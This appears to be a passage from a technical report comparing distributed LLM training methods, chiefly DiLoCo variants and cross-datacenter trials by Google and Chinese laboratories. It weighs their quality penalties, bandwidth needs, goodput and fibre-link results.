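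For four copies at 10 billion parameters, r is 2.096/2.090, or 1.0029, and r^21 is 1.06, so four copies need about 6% more compute than data-parallel training. For two copies, r is 2.086/2.090 and r^21 is 0.96, so on this direct reading, splitting the run in two needs no extra compute.

A second route gives a less favourable answer. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their tuned DiLoCo runs together, with M as the number of copies:

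$$L \approx 19.2 \times N^{-0.0985} \times M^{0.0116}$$

Holding the loss L fixed and replacing N with compute C, which grows with the square of N, gives

$$\frac{C_M}{C_1} = M^{\,2 \times 0.0116/0.0985} = M^{0.236}$$

which is 1.18 for two copies, 1.39 for four and 1.63 for eight. This table puts the results side by side:

| Extra compute needed | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
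| 2.4B, against data-parallel | −3% | +6% | +25% |
| 10B, against data-parallel | −4% | +6% | – |
| 2.4B, against one-copy DiLoCo | +6% | +15% | +36% |
| 10B, against one-copy DiLoCo | 0% | +11% | – |
| Joint formula, any size | +18% | +39% | +63% |

For two copies, estimates of the penalty range from zero to 18%. Part of the spread comes from the baseline, because the joint formula compares two copies with one-copy DiLoCo, which performs better than data-parallel training. Most of it arises because the formula has a single exponent for the number of copies, so it predicts that a second copy raises loss by 0.8% at every model size. The measured increase was 0.7% at 35 million parameters, 0.3% at 2.4 billion and zero at 10 billion. The formula therefore applies the small models' penalty to large ones. Charles and colleagues tested a version in which the effect of extra copies changes with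 model size. Its average error on losses held out of the fit was 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for the single-exponent formula.

The direct results deserve more weight for that reason, but at 10 billion parameters they rest on single runs with predicted settings. The fitted curves can't settle which method is better either. The data-parallel curve predicts a loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, and the measured loss was 2.09, about 3.5% higher. Charles and colleagues call that accuracy good, and it is good enough for planning a run, but the gaps between methods are a tenth of that size. Their separate curves for each number of copies predicted that four copies would overtake data-parallel training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but in the actual runs four copies were still behind at 10 billion.

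Loss also fell more slowly between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters than the curve predicts. At the measured slope, removing a 1% excess in loss takes about 30% more compute instead of 23%, so the four-copy penalty at 10 billion parameters would be 8% instead of 6%.

In all these comparisons, data-parallel training uses its best batch size. A developer with many chips may want a larger batch, because more chips can then work at once, which shortens the run. But as Charles and colleagues enlarged the batch, the loss of data-parallel training rose quickly and passed that of two and four copies, and eventually that of eight. Their fits put the best batch for two copies at about three times the best data-parallel batch for a 10-billion-parameter model. The penalty for splitting a run may therefore be smaller than the table suggests when a developer uses a large batch to finish sooner.

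Most developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Charles and colleagues repeated some runs with 4 and 16 times as many tokens, without retuning, and found the ranking of the methods essentially unchanged.

### A second study finds a penalty for two copies

Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *MuLoCo*, at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila. They also used 20 tokens per parameter and a sync every 30 steps, tuned every method at five sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters, and tested up to 16 copies. They mainly studied Muon, a newer optimizer that gives all directions in a weight matrix's update about the same strength. They used it in place of AdamW for the steps each copy takes between syncs. The table compares each method with data-parallel training that uses the same optimizer.

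| Copies | Charles and colleagues, 2.4B, AdamW | Thérien and colleagues, 1.8B, AdamW | Thérien and colleagues, 3.1B, AdamW | Thérien and colleagues, 3.1B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| 2 | −0.1% | +0.4% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| 4 | +0.3% | +0.7% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| 8 | +1.1% | +1.5% | +1.7% | +1.3% |
| 16 | – | +3.6% | +3.3% | +1.7% |

With AdamW, every gap from two copies upward is wider than Google's. Two copies beat data-parallel training by 0.5% at 416 and 914 million parameters but fell behind it at 1.8 and 3.1 billion, the reverse of the trend Charles and colleagues found. Thérien and colleagues do not know why, but they list differences in tuning, training text and loss calculation among the possible causes.

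At 3.1 billion parameters, a 0.5% excess in loss corresponds to about 10% more compute, using the conversion above. Thérien and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a loss of 1.71 instead of falling toward zero, which gives about 12%. They suspect that this floor is too high, so 12% is probably an overestimate. For eight copies, the two methods give 42% and 50%.

For 16 copies, the second study supports the claim that larger models lose less. The gap with AdamW fell from 5.3% at 150 million parameters to 3.3% at 3.1 billion. Thérien and colleagues then trained a 15-billion-parameter model with predicted settings, the largest controlled test in either study. The 16-copy loss was 0.4% above data-parallel training in one of their tables and 1.0% above in another, so the gap at that size is uncertain, but both figures continue the decline. On the MMLU exam, the 16-copy model scored 54.2%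 and the data-parallel model 57.2%.

Based on the two studies, the quality penalty for two copies that sync every 30 steps is probably between zero and about 12%, with 18% as a cautious figure. Muon seems to bring the penalty close to zero. Nobody has published a controlled comparison for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Why a few large sites lose less than many small ones

DiLoCo doesn't need more copies as chips are added, because any number of chips at one site can train a single copy by the ordinary data-parallel method. INTELLECT-1 spread 112 chips over 14 copies because each server held its own copy. The same chips at two sites could have trained two copies, and by the joint formula the penalty would have been 18% instead of 86%.

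Epoch AI used Google's results to estimate how far training over the internet could scale. It put the increase in compute from one node to eight at a factor of 1.5, between the 1.36 measured at 2.4 billion parameters and the 1.63 from the joint formula. If each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies compute by another 1.5, 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times the compute of a centralized run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, since Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies.

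Later experiments with more copies suggest that Epoch AI's rule may be optimistic, at least for small models. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 copies. With AdamW, the loss was 1.7% higher than in data-parallel training at eight copies and 12% higher at 96. At the exchange rate used here, 12% corresponds to about ten times the compute, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives 2.4 times for 96 copies. The penalty would probably be smaller for a larger model.

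The same experiments help to explain where the penalty comes from. The obvious suspect is drift: copies that train alone move apart, and the average of several different models is worse than any one well-trained model. To test this, Belilovsky and colleagues had the copies of a 178-million-parameter model sync after every single step, which leaves them no time to drift. With 64 copies, the loss was still 9.6% above data-parallel training, compared with 11.4% when the copies synced every 30 steps. (The two set-ups also combined the copies differently, so the comparison is not exact.)

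Most of the penalty in that test must therefore have another cause, and Belilovsky and colleagues trace it to how AdamW handles noise. With 64 copies, each copy computes its gradient from only a sixty-fourth of the batch, which makes the gradient noisy. AdamW rescales each number in the gradient according to that number's recent size. In data-parallel training, the copies average their gradients before rescaling them, which cancels much of the noise. In DiLoCo, each copy rescales its own noisy gradient, and averaging the results later does not fully remove the effect of that noise. Gradients are far less noisy when two sites each process half of a large batch.

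Developers can reduce the penalty by changing the optimizer or the way the copies' updates are combined, though there is much less to gain with two copies than with many. Belilovsky and colleagues used an optimizer called SPlus, which rotates the gradient into a more suitable set of directions and then keeps only the sign of each number. With it, training 96 copies raised the loss by only 2.1%. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports a loss more than 2% below ordinary DiLoCo's at eight copies, with either a changed averaging step or Muon.

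### Longer intervals between syncs

The losses so far all come from runs that synced at least every 30 steps. A run over slow links may need to go hundreds of steps between syncs, and there is less evidence about intervals that long. Charles and colleagues varied the number of steps between syncs, H, from 1 to 300, retuning only the second optimizer's learning rate. Syncing at every step gave the worst results. When H was greater than 1, loss rose with the interval, but more slowly for larger models. They concluded that large models can sync quite rarely with little harm.

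Other results are less reassuring. In the OpenDiLoCo tests of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, lengthening the interval from 125 to 500 steps roughly tripled the extra compute. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested intervals of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps. For a DiLoCo variant close to the original in quality, perplexity rose from 19.42 at 100 steps to 23.17 at 500, about a 6% increase in loss. In the same paper, DiLoCo sometimes beat data-parallel training at 160 million parameters but trailed it at 600 million and 1.5 billion. This conflicts with Google's finding that DiLoCo improves with model size, but the smallest model was also trained on a different dataset, WikiText, which may explain the difference.

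Thérien and colleagues tried intervals of up to 240 steps between syncs with eight copies of a 416-million-parameter model. Muon kept its advantage over AdamW at every interval, so the choice of optimizer still matters when syncs are rare. Nobody has measured the quality penalty for a large model with two copies and an interval of 100 to 300 steps, but it is probably somewhat higher than the penalty at 30 steps.

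### Bandwidth for models of 405 and 671 billion parameters

To show the bandwidth saved by longer intervals, Charles and colleagues simulated how much a run needs to reach a given compute utilization. The next table shows their results, in gigabits per second, for Meta's Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion).

| Model and method | 50% utilization | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
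| 405B, data-parallel | 126.5 | 222.3 | 268.3 | 323.8 |
| 405B, H = 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 33.9 |
| 405B, H = 300 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| 671B, data-parallel | 323.8 | 569.0 | 686.6 | 686.6 |
| 671B, H = 100 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 41.0 | 72.0 |
| 671B, H = 300 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 |

Within each row, the required bandwidth rises steeply at high utilization. For the 405-billion-parameter model at H = 100, going from 50% to 80% utilization takes 5.5 gigabits per second more, and going from 80% to 95% takes another 26. An operator with limited capacity might reasonably settle for 80 or 90%. Tripling the interval cuts the requirement to between a third and a half, but may reduce the model's quality.

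DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice as much bandwidth as Llama 3 because it has 1.7 times as many weights to send and less computing time between syncs. Its steps take 20 seconds, compared with 26 for Llama 3, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Many recent large models have this design, so the lower rows may be a better guide to them.

These figures come from a simulator that Douillard and colleagues built for *Streaming DiLoCo*. It breaks each training step into the forward pass, backward pass and data exchange of every layer, then adds up how long the chips wait. It models only the bandwidth between datacenters, not the networks inside them. It tests a fixed series of bandwidths, each about 21% above the last, so small differences in the table mean little. The short formula from the first section is also close to the simulator's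 results at high utilization. For the 405-billion-parameter model at H = 100 and 16 gigabits per second, the formula gives 87% and the simulator gives 90%.

The step times matter just as much. Charles and colleagues assumed that chips reach 60% of their theoretical maximum, compared with 36 to 41% in INTELLECT-1. At 40%, a step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take 39 seconds instead of 26, so the run would need a third less bandwidth. Adding chips without enlarging the batch shortens the steps and increases the bandwidth needed, as in the INTELLECT-1 example.

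Compressing the updates would lower all the DiLoCo figures, which are consistent with 16 bits per weight. Thérien and colleagues found that rounding updates to 4 bits left the loss of their 416-million-parameter model practically unchanged, at 2.72 to 2.73 with eight copies. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by at least 0.9%. If 4-bit rounding works as well for much larger models, the 405-billion-parameter run at H = 100 would need about 4 gigabits per second instead of 16 for 90% utilization.

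The DiLoCo rows also assume blocking syncs. Overlapped syncs would need less bandwidth, and *LACCO* (2026) measured their effect on quality for a model of 134 million parameters with H = 30. With two copies, applying each averaged update late raised the loss by 2.9% compared with blocking DiLoCo. Eager DiLoCo, in which each copy uses its own newest update as a stand-in until the other copy's arrives, raised it by only 0.2%, which about 4% more compute would offset. The stand-in works well with two copies because a copy's own update already makes up half of the average. With 16 copies it makes up only a sixteenth, and eager DiLoCo raised the loss by 9.6%.

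## Google's run across four US regions

Google has also tried overlapped syncs over real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an April announcement, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The chips kept computing during the transfers, and no copy of the model had to wait for another. The run used Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 method that sends the model in pieces while training continues, and Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 method that lets sites train the same model even when some are slow or broken.

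### Sending the model in pieces

In the original DiLoCo, the long-distance links sit idle most of the time and then carry the whole model at once. For the 405-billion-parameter model from the previous section, with 26-second steps and a sync every 100 steps, the outer update is 6,480 gigabits at 16 bits per weight. To hide that transfer behind a single training step, two sites would need a link of 249 gigabits per second. If the software instead cuts the model into 25 pieces and sends one every four steps, each piece is 259 gigabits. Hiding it behind one step takes 10 gigabits per second, and hiding it behind four takes 2.5. The total amount of data is the same, but the peak is far lower because the transfers are spread across the 100 steps.

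In Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues divided their models into fragments of three layers each, taken from different depths. Each fragment still syncs every H training steps, but at a different time from the others. With two fragments and H = 100, one syncs at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. In a 24-layer model, which has eight fragments, this cut peak bandwidth to an eighth.

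The second change is to overlap communication with training. A copy sends its update for a fragment, goes on training, and collects the combined result a set number of steps later. By then it has changed the fragment further, so it can average its own version with the incoming one. In a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. In simulations of a 100-billion-parameter model, delays beyond five steps brought little extra utilization, so Douillard and colleagues advise against longer ones. *LACCO* measured a much larger rise in loss, 2.9%, for late updates, possibly because a transfer that lasts a whole round delays the update by all H steps, while a fragment arrives only a few steps late.

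Third, the copies send each number in the outer update in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. The receiving copy adds the numbers in 32-bit precision. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this.

They then tested all three changes together on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two copies and H = 100. This is close to what a developer with two sites would use, though the model is small. The hours in the table are estimates.

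| Training tokens | Loss, data-parallel | Loss, Streaming DiLoCo | Data sent, data-parallel | Data sent, Streaming DiLoCo | Hours at 1 Gbit/s, data-parallel | Hours at 1 Gbit/s, Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 441 TB | 1.1 TB | 109 | 0.88 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 1,767 TB | 4.4 TB | 438 | 3.5 |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4,418 TB | 11 TB | 1,097 | 8.75 |

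Streaming DiLoCo sent 1/400 as much data as data-parallel training and matched or slightly beat its loss. Synchronizing less often cut the data by a factor of 100, and sending 4-bit numbers cut it by another factor of 4. With unlimited bandwidth, the longest run would take 6.75 hours, so utilization at 1 gigabit per second is 77%.

The result suggests that two copies of a model can synchronize every 100 steps without losing quality, which is better than some of the tests in the previous section implied. But it comes from one team and one model size. On another dataset, Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 did slightly worse than data-parallel training for small models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

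In simulation, Streaming DiLoCo reached 95% utilization with 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. Data-parallel training needed about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second for the same three sizes. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement stays roughly flat because each step takes longer with a larger model, which leaves more time for the larger transfers. Epoch AI estimates that the method reduces bandwidth about 100-fold overall.

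All forms of DiLoCo also need about 66% more memory than data-parallel training, to hold the shared weights and the second optimizer's running total. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this in a server's ordinary memory, because it uses only one fragment at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the extra load on the chips' own memory is then about 2%.

### Letting each copy run at its own speed

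Streaming DiLoCo still requires every copy to stay in step. If one site slows down or fails, the others eventually have to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes that requirement by putting a central process, called the syncer, between the copies. The syncer runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. In Google's experiments the model had 24 fragments and H was also 24, so one fragment came due at every step. One cycle goes as follows:

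1. Each copy trains on its own share of the text and never stops to wait. After every step it tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment comes due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of copies, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower copies can take part. This is the grace period.
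4. The syncer collects the fragment from the copies that have reported and combines their changes. Copies that have processed more text count for more.
5. The syncer applies the second optimizer, as in ordinary DiLoCo, and sends the new fragment to every copy. Each copy overwrites its old version and carries on.

The grace period uses time in which the copies are busy anyway. They expect each fragment back after two steps, so the time to spare is

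$$\text{slack} = 2 \times t_{\text{step}} - (t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{sync}})$$

where t_step is the length of a step, t_quorum the time until enough copies have reported, and t_sync the time the exchange takes. With 5-second steps, a quorum after 1 second and an exchange of 4 seconds, the slack is 5 seconds. The syncer may use part of that to wait for late copies, and no chip stands idle as a result.

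For the fourth step, each copy's share in the average is proportional to

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

Suppose one copy has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. A second copy runs at half the speed and has taken 12 steps of the same size, so it counts half as much as the first. A third has lost half its chips and has taken 24 steps of 500,000 tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as the second, but its smaller batches gave noisier gradients, so it counts a quarter as much as the first.

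Google's team also changed how the syncer averages updates from the model's copies. These updates point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and the plain average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. The new method averages lengths and directions separately, which keeps the combined update at its normal length for any number of copies. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 copies, using the method for everything except the model's word table raised the average score on text tests from 52.7% to 54.5%. With eight copies, the gain on text tests was only 0.3 points, and with two, plain averaging shrinks the update less, so there is less to correct.

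When a copy drops out, the syncer continues without it. After a short interruption, the copy resumes with slightly old weights and receives a fresh version of every fragment over the next 24 steps. After a long interruption, it downloads the current state from a healthy copy, which keeps training during the download. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had to pause every node when a new one joined.

### The 12-billion-parameter run

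Google trained the 12-billion-parameter model using eight copies: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, training this way was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

That figure compares Decoupled DiLoCo with data-parallel training over the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* puts it at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had reserved only the minimum bandwidth. Anyone planning to use data-parallel training between regions would reserve faster links.

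More usefully, the same paper compares the four-region run with a Decoupled DiLoCo run that kept all eight copies in one datacenter. The two took about the same time per step. The exchange between regions was slower than inside the datacenter, but it reliably fitted within one training step, so the waiting penalty was close to zero.

These results are consistent. If data-parallel training took 20 times as long per step, exchanging the whole gradient took as long as about 19 steps of computing. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a twenty-fourth of the model at each step, which at the same precision takes about 0.8 of a step's computing time, or about 0.4 if the slowdown was only 10-fold. Either way, the transfer finishes within that time. Chips 1.25 to 2.5 times as fast would have filled the links, and the team would have needed more bandwidth, smaller updates or a longer interval.

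Google published the speed of this run but no evaluation loss or benchmark scores for the model, so the run's quality penalty is unknown. The conditions were also favourable, because one company supplied the chips and software at every site and all the links were within one country. The run did not test whether a developer can lease steady capacity across borders, which matters more than the added distance. Douillard calls the method practical for production-level training, but the announcement names no released model that Google trained with it.

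### Bandwidth for two and eight datacenters

The announcement also compares the bandwidth that each method needs: 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 for data-parallel training, across eight datacenters. These numbers come from a simulation, and they apply to a 5-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps at 95% utilization. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit updates. The paper gives results for two datacenters as well:

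| Gbit/s needed for 95% utilization, 1-second steps | Two datacenters | Eight datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.49 | 0.84 |

With 5-second steps, two datacenters need only 0.10 gigabits per second with 4-bit updates, and data-parallel training needs 23.

The Decoupled DiLoCo figures look somewhat low. At 4 bits per weight, 5 billion weights come to 20 gigabits. If the simulation used the same 24-step cycle as the experiments, two datacenters would have to send that amount about every 25 seconds, which takes 0.8 gigabits per second rather than the reported 0.49. The same calculation for eight datacenters gives 1.4 gigabits per second. The reported figures may be lower because the simulation leaves out part of the model. The higher figures are safer for planning and are still about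 140 times lower than those for data-parallel training.

Using 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, which would take about 2% more compute to offset at the conversion rate used earlier. Using 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2 bits, probably because of its store of leftovers.

### Accuracy

Google compared the quality of finished models mostly by benchmark scores, not evaluation loss. The announcement gives an average of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data-parallel training. Those numbers seem to come from a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Across seven text tests and seven vision tests, that model averaged 64.4% with data-parallel training. With Decoupled DiLoCo, it averaged 64.3% without simulated failures, 64.7% with lighter ones and 64.2% with heavy ones, so a difference of 0.3 points is within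 the noise.

The next table covers every size of ordinary ("dense") model for which the paper compares the two methods. Decoupled DiLoCo always used eight copies, and none of these runs had simulated failures. The averages for the 2-billion-parameter model come from its individual scores.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
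|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5B | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9B | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2B | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5B | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Google's team concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data-parallel training at every size, which seems right for text. On vision, it was behind in all three shorter runs, and at 5 billion parameters it was behind on all seven tests. The gap disappeared when the models trained for much longer, as most developers now do.

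Benchmark scores are also an imprecise measure of any quality penalty. In another experiment, the team gave a 2-billion-parameter model extra compute during half of its training steps. When this raised total compute by 12.5%, the average score on text and vision benchmarks rose by about 0.25 points with data-parallel training and by less than 0.1 with Decoupled DiLoCo. A gap of 0.3 points could therefore correspond to a penalty of 10% or more. The scores rule out a large drop in quality with eight copies, but they are consistent with both no penalty and the penalty of about 10% implied by some of the loss measurements in the previous section.

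After light further training to follow instructions, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than the data-parallel model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (18.6% versus 21.4%), but higher on school mathematics problems (35.4% versus 23.8%).

### Simulated failures

Large runs lose time to frequent chip failures. Google measured this with *goodput*, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. A run that continues with some chips missing has lower goodput. Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips.

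Douillard reports a goodput of 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% for data-parallel training at that failure rate. The 27% is for a version in which every chip stops whenever one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also includes a stronger "elastic" baseline, which drops the group of chips containing the failed one and continues with the rest, pausing the whole cluster for some tens of seconds each time to reorganize. Its goodput is 58%. Google had already described using this version for its Gemini models in 2025, so the fairer comparison is 88% with 58%.

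| Simulated chips | Data-parallel | Elastic data-parallel | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 1,200,000 | 27% | 58% | 70% | 82% | 88% |

More copies help because a failure interrupts only the copy it happens in. As a rule of thumb, a run with M copies has the same goodput as a single-copy run with 1/M as many chips. In the table, for example, a run with two copies and 300,000 chips in total has the same goodput as elastic training with 150,000.

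The clusters in the table are larger than any a developer would plausibly split between China and a rented site abroad. Elastic training loses 12% at 150,000 chips. If the loss shrinks in proportion, it is about 1% at 10,000 chips, so splitting the run could save at most that much. At this size, the method is more useful for keeping a run going when a whole site or link fails. Google's team removed entire copies of the model during training and brought them back later without stopping the run.

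The same design lets a developer add chips for part of a run. The team started with four copies and added more at intervals to imitate spare capacity at night, keeping the total compute fixed. When half of the compute came from periods with twice the usual number of copies, training took 0.75 times as long as with four copies throughout, which is the best possible result. Data-parallel training with the same extra chips took 1.02 times as long, because moving the model to the new sites and syncing with them used up the time saved. In the most extreme case, going from 4 to 16 copies, Decoupled DiLoCo took 0.62 times as long and ended with a loss 0.23% higher, a gap that about 5% more compute would close. A developer who can rent foreign chips only some of the time could therefore still use them.

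### Two generations of Google's chips

Sites often have chips of different ages. To test this, Google's team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight copies, four on each of two generations of its TPU chips. (The announcement names them as v6e and v5p, while one passage of the paper has v5e instead of v6e.) The slowest copies ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed. It then compared three ways of running the syncer:

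| Quorum | Grace period | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight copies | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One copy | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One copy | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The cluster lost 16% of its time waiting for all eight copies. With a quorum of one and no grace period, no chip waited, but the model was much worse. Usually only one copy was ready, so the syncer kept updating the shared weights from a single copy instead of an average. Adding a grace period gave the other copies time to report, and the accuracy was then about the same as when every copy waited.

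In this test, the method removed nearly all of the penalty from using hardware of unequal speeds. But the speeds differed only modestly, and the model trained on only 26 billion tokens, so small differences in quality could easily have gone unnoticed. Douillard and colleagues had earlier found that Streaming DiLoCo tolerates one of two copies receiving its updates up to five steps late, but that test was also on a small model. If one site were half as fast as the other, the faster site's updates would dominate the average. Google has not published a test with a gap that wide. Both generations of TPU also run Google's own software, so the team avoided most of the work needed to train one model on chips from different manufacturers.

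## Chinese trials over dedicated fibre and with mixed chips

Chinese laboratories and telecom operators have tried synchronizing at every step over long distances and training one model on chips from different makers, both of which Google avoided in its four-region run. A white paper from the Chinese networking institute Purple Mountain Laboratories, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), explains why. It describes China's advanced computing capacity as scarce, mixed and scattered. Export controls have made Nvidia's best chips rare, Chinese makers sell many incompatible designs, and local governments have spread the chips over many cities.

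Over dedicated fibre, the split runs with published figures lost 2 to 11% of their speed. They should have lost no model quality, because they synced at every step. Mixing chips seems to add little to the slowdown, at least when each site trains its own copy of the model. The evidence is uneven, because the longest-distance run with full measurements used only 24 chips and the largest run has no published distances.

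### What dedicated fibre changes

On the public internet, a training run shares each link with other traffic. When a link fills up, routers queue packets or drop them, so the delay varies and the sender must resend some data. An operator with its own fibre, or with reserved capacity on someone else's, gets fixed bandwidth, few lost packets and an almost constant delay.

Lost packets do more harm over long distances. Chips in a datacenter usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes straight into another machine's memory. With the common version of RDMA, a single missing or out-of-order packet can make the sender resend a lot of data. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km and back, and in that time a link of 100 gigabits per second sends 2 gigabits, all of which the sender may have to resend.

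周 and colleagues therefore put a gateway at the edge of each site. The gateway immediately acknowledges each packet to the sender, keeps a copy, and resends only the packets that the far side reports missing. A similar technique from China Mobile moved 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 km, according to 中国电子报's *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025). That result did not involve a training run.

The white paper also reports a direct test of reserved capacity. 周 and colleagues trained a model across datacenters in Qingyang and Hangzhou, joined by more than 2,000 km of fibre. On a quiet link, each training step took 68.4 seconds. Competing traffic on the same link raised that to 171.1 seconds. When they reserved capacity for the run, a step took 70.2 seconds despite the competing traffic.

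### One copy split by layers

In the runs covered so far, every site held a full copy of the model. 周 and colleagues instead used pipeline parallelism, which splits a single copy so that one site holds the early layers and the other holds the later ones. In the forward pass, the first site sends its intermediate results to the second, which finishes the prediction. In the backward pass, the second site sends back the gradients of those results. Every weight is updated after every step, as in single-site training, so there is no quality penalty.

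The model had 101 billion parameters, and it ran on 24 H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The efficiency figures compare tokens per chip per second with the same job at one site:

| Set-up | Step time, one site | Step time, two sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sequences per batch | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| 30 sequences, transfers overlapped with computing | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
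| 128 sequences per batch | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The larger batch also made the single-site run 23% faster per chip, for a reason unrelated to distance. A pipeline processes each batch in small portions, called micro-batches, and its later stages have nothing to do until the first portion reaches them. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share is

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

The run had six stages. The small batch had 15 micro-batches, which leaves the chips idle a quarter of the time. The large one had 64, which cuts the idle share to 7% and should raise speed by 24%, close to the measured gain. Developers of large models use large batches, so 98% is the more relevant figure. (周 and colleagues list overlap as switched off in that test. But the second site added only 4.4 seconds per step, compared with 7.7 for the small batch, although four times as much data crossed the link.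 Overlap was probably on.)

Pipeline parallelism needed little bandwidth here because the run was small. The model is an enlarged version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that passes 4,096 numbers per token between layers. At 16 bits per number, a batch of 30 sequences sends 32 gigabits each way per step, whereas a full gradient would be about 1,600 gigabits. The measured times fit this estimate. At 400 megabits per second, 32 gigabits take 80 seconds each way, and a step took 185 seconds when the team limited a link to that speed.

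This traffic grows with the amount of text the run processes. The 24 chips needed an average of only 0.5 gigabits per second each way, but 10,000 chips working at the same speed would need about 220. The trial shows that 2,000 km of fibre need not slow a pipeline much, but not that a large run could work over a low-bandwidth link.

### China Telecom and DeepLink

China Telecom has tested far more chips over shorter distances. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper from China Telecom and Huawei, describes training on 1,024 chips in two datacenters 120 km apart. It reports a 3% performance loss from the long link. The team limited the loss by changing the pattern in which chips combine their data, adjusting the traffic of individual servers, and giving critical packets priority.

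MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports what may be the same trial, with the same distance and number of chips. The run trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using both pipeline and data parallelism, at more than 95% of the speed of centralized training. Each wavelength of light in the fibre carried 800 gigabits per second, and one fibre can carry many wavelengths at once.

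Developing Telecoms reported that a later China Telecom trial extended the distance to 500 km. If a link failed, traffic switched to another within 50 milliseconds, so that training could continue.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has announced long-distance training on mixed chips. Its DeepLink system connected datacenters in Shanghai and Jinan over more than 1,500 km, according to a 2025 news item republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The item also mentions stable training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and further connections between Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou. Soon afterwards, 周 and colleagues wrote that the industry had regrettably published few details of such trials.

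| Trial | Distance | Model | Chips | Efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | over 2,000 km | 101B | 24 | 89–98% of one site | White paper with step times |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km | – | 1,024 | 97% | Journal paper |
| China Telecom, GPT-3 | 120 km | 175B | 1,024 | over 95% of one site | Trade press |
| China Telecom, longer link | 500 km | 177B | 1,024 | – | Trade press |
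| DeepLink | over 1,500 km | hundreds of billions | mixed | – | News item |

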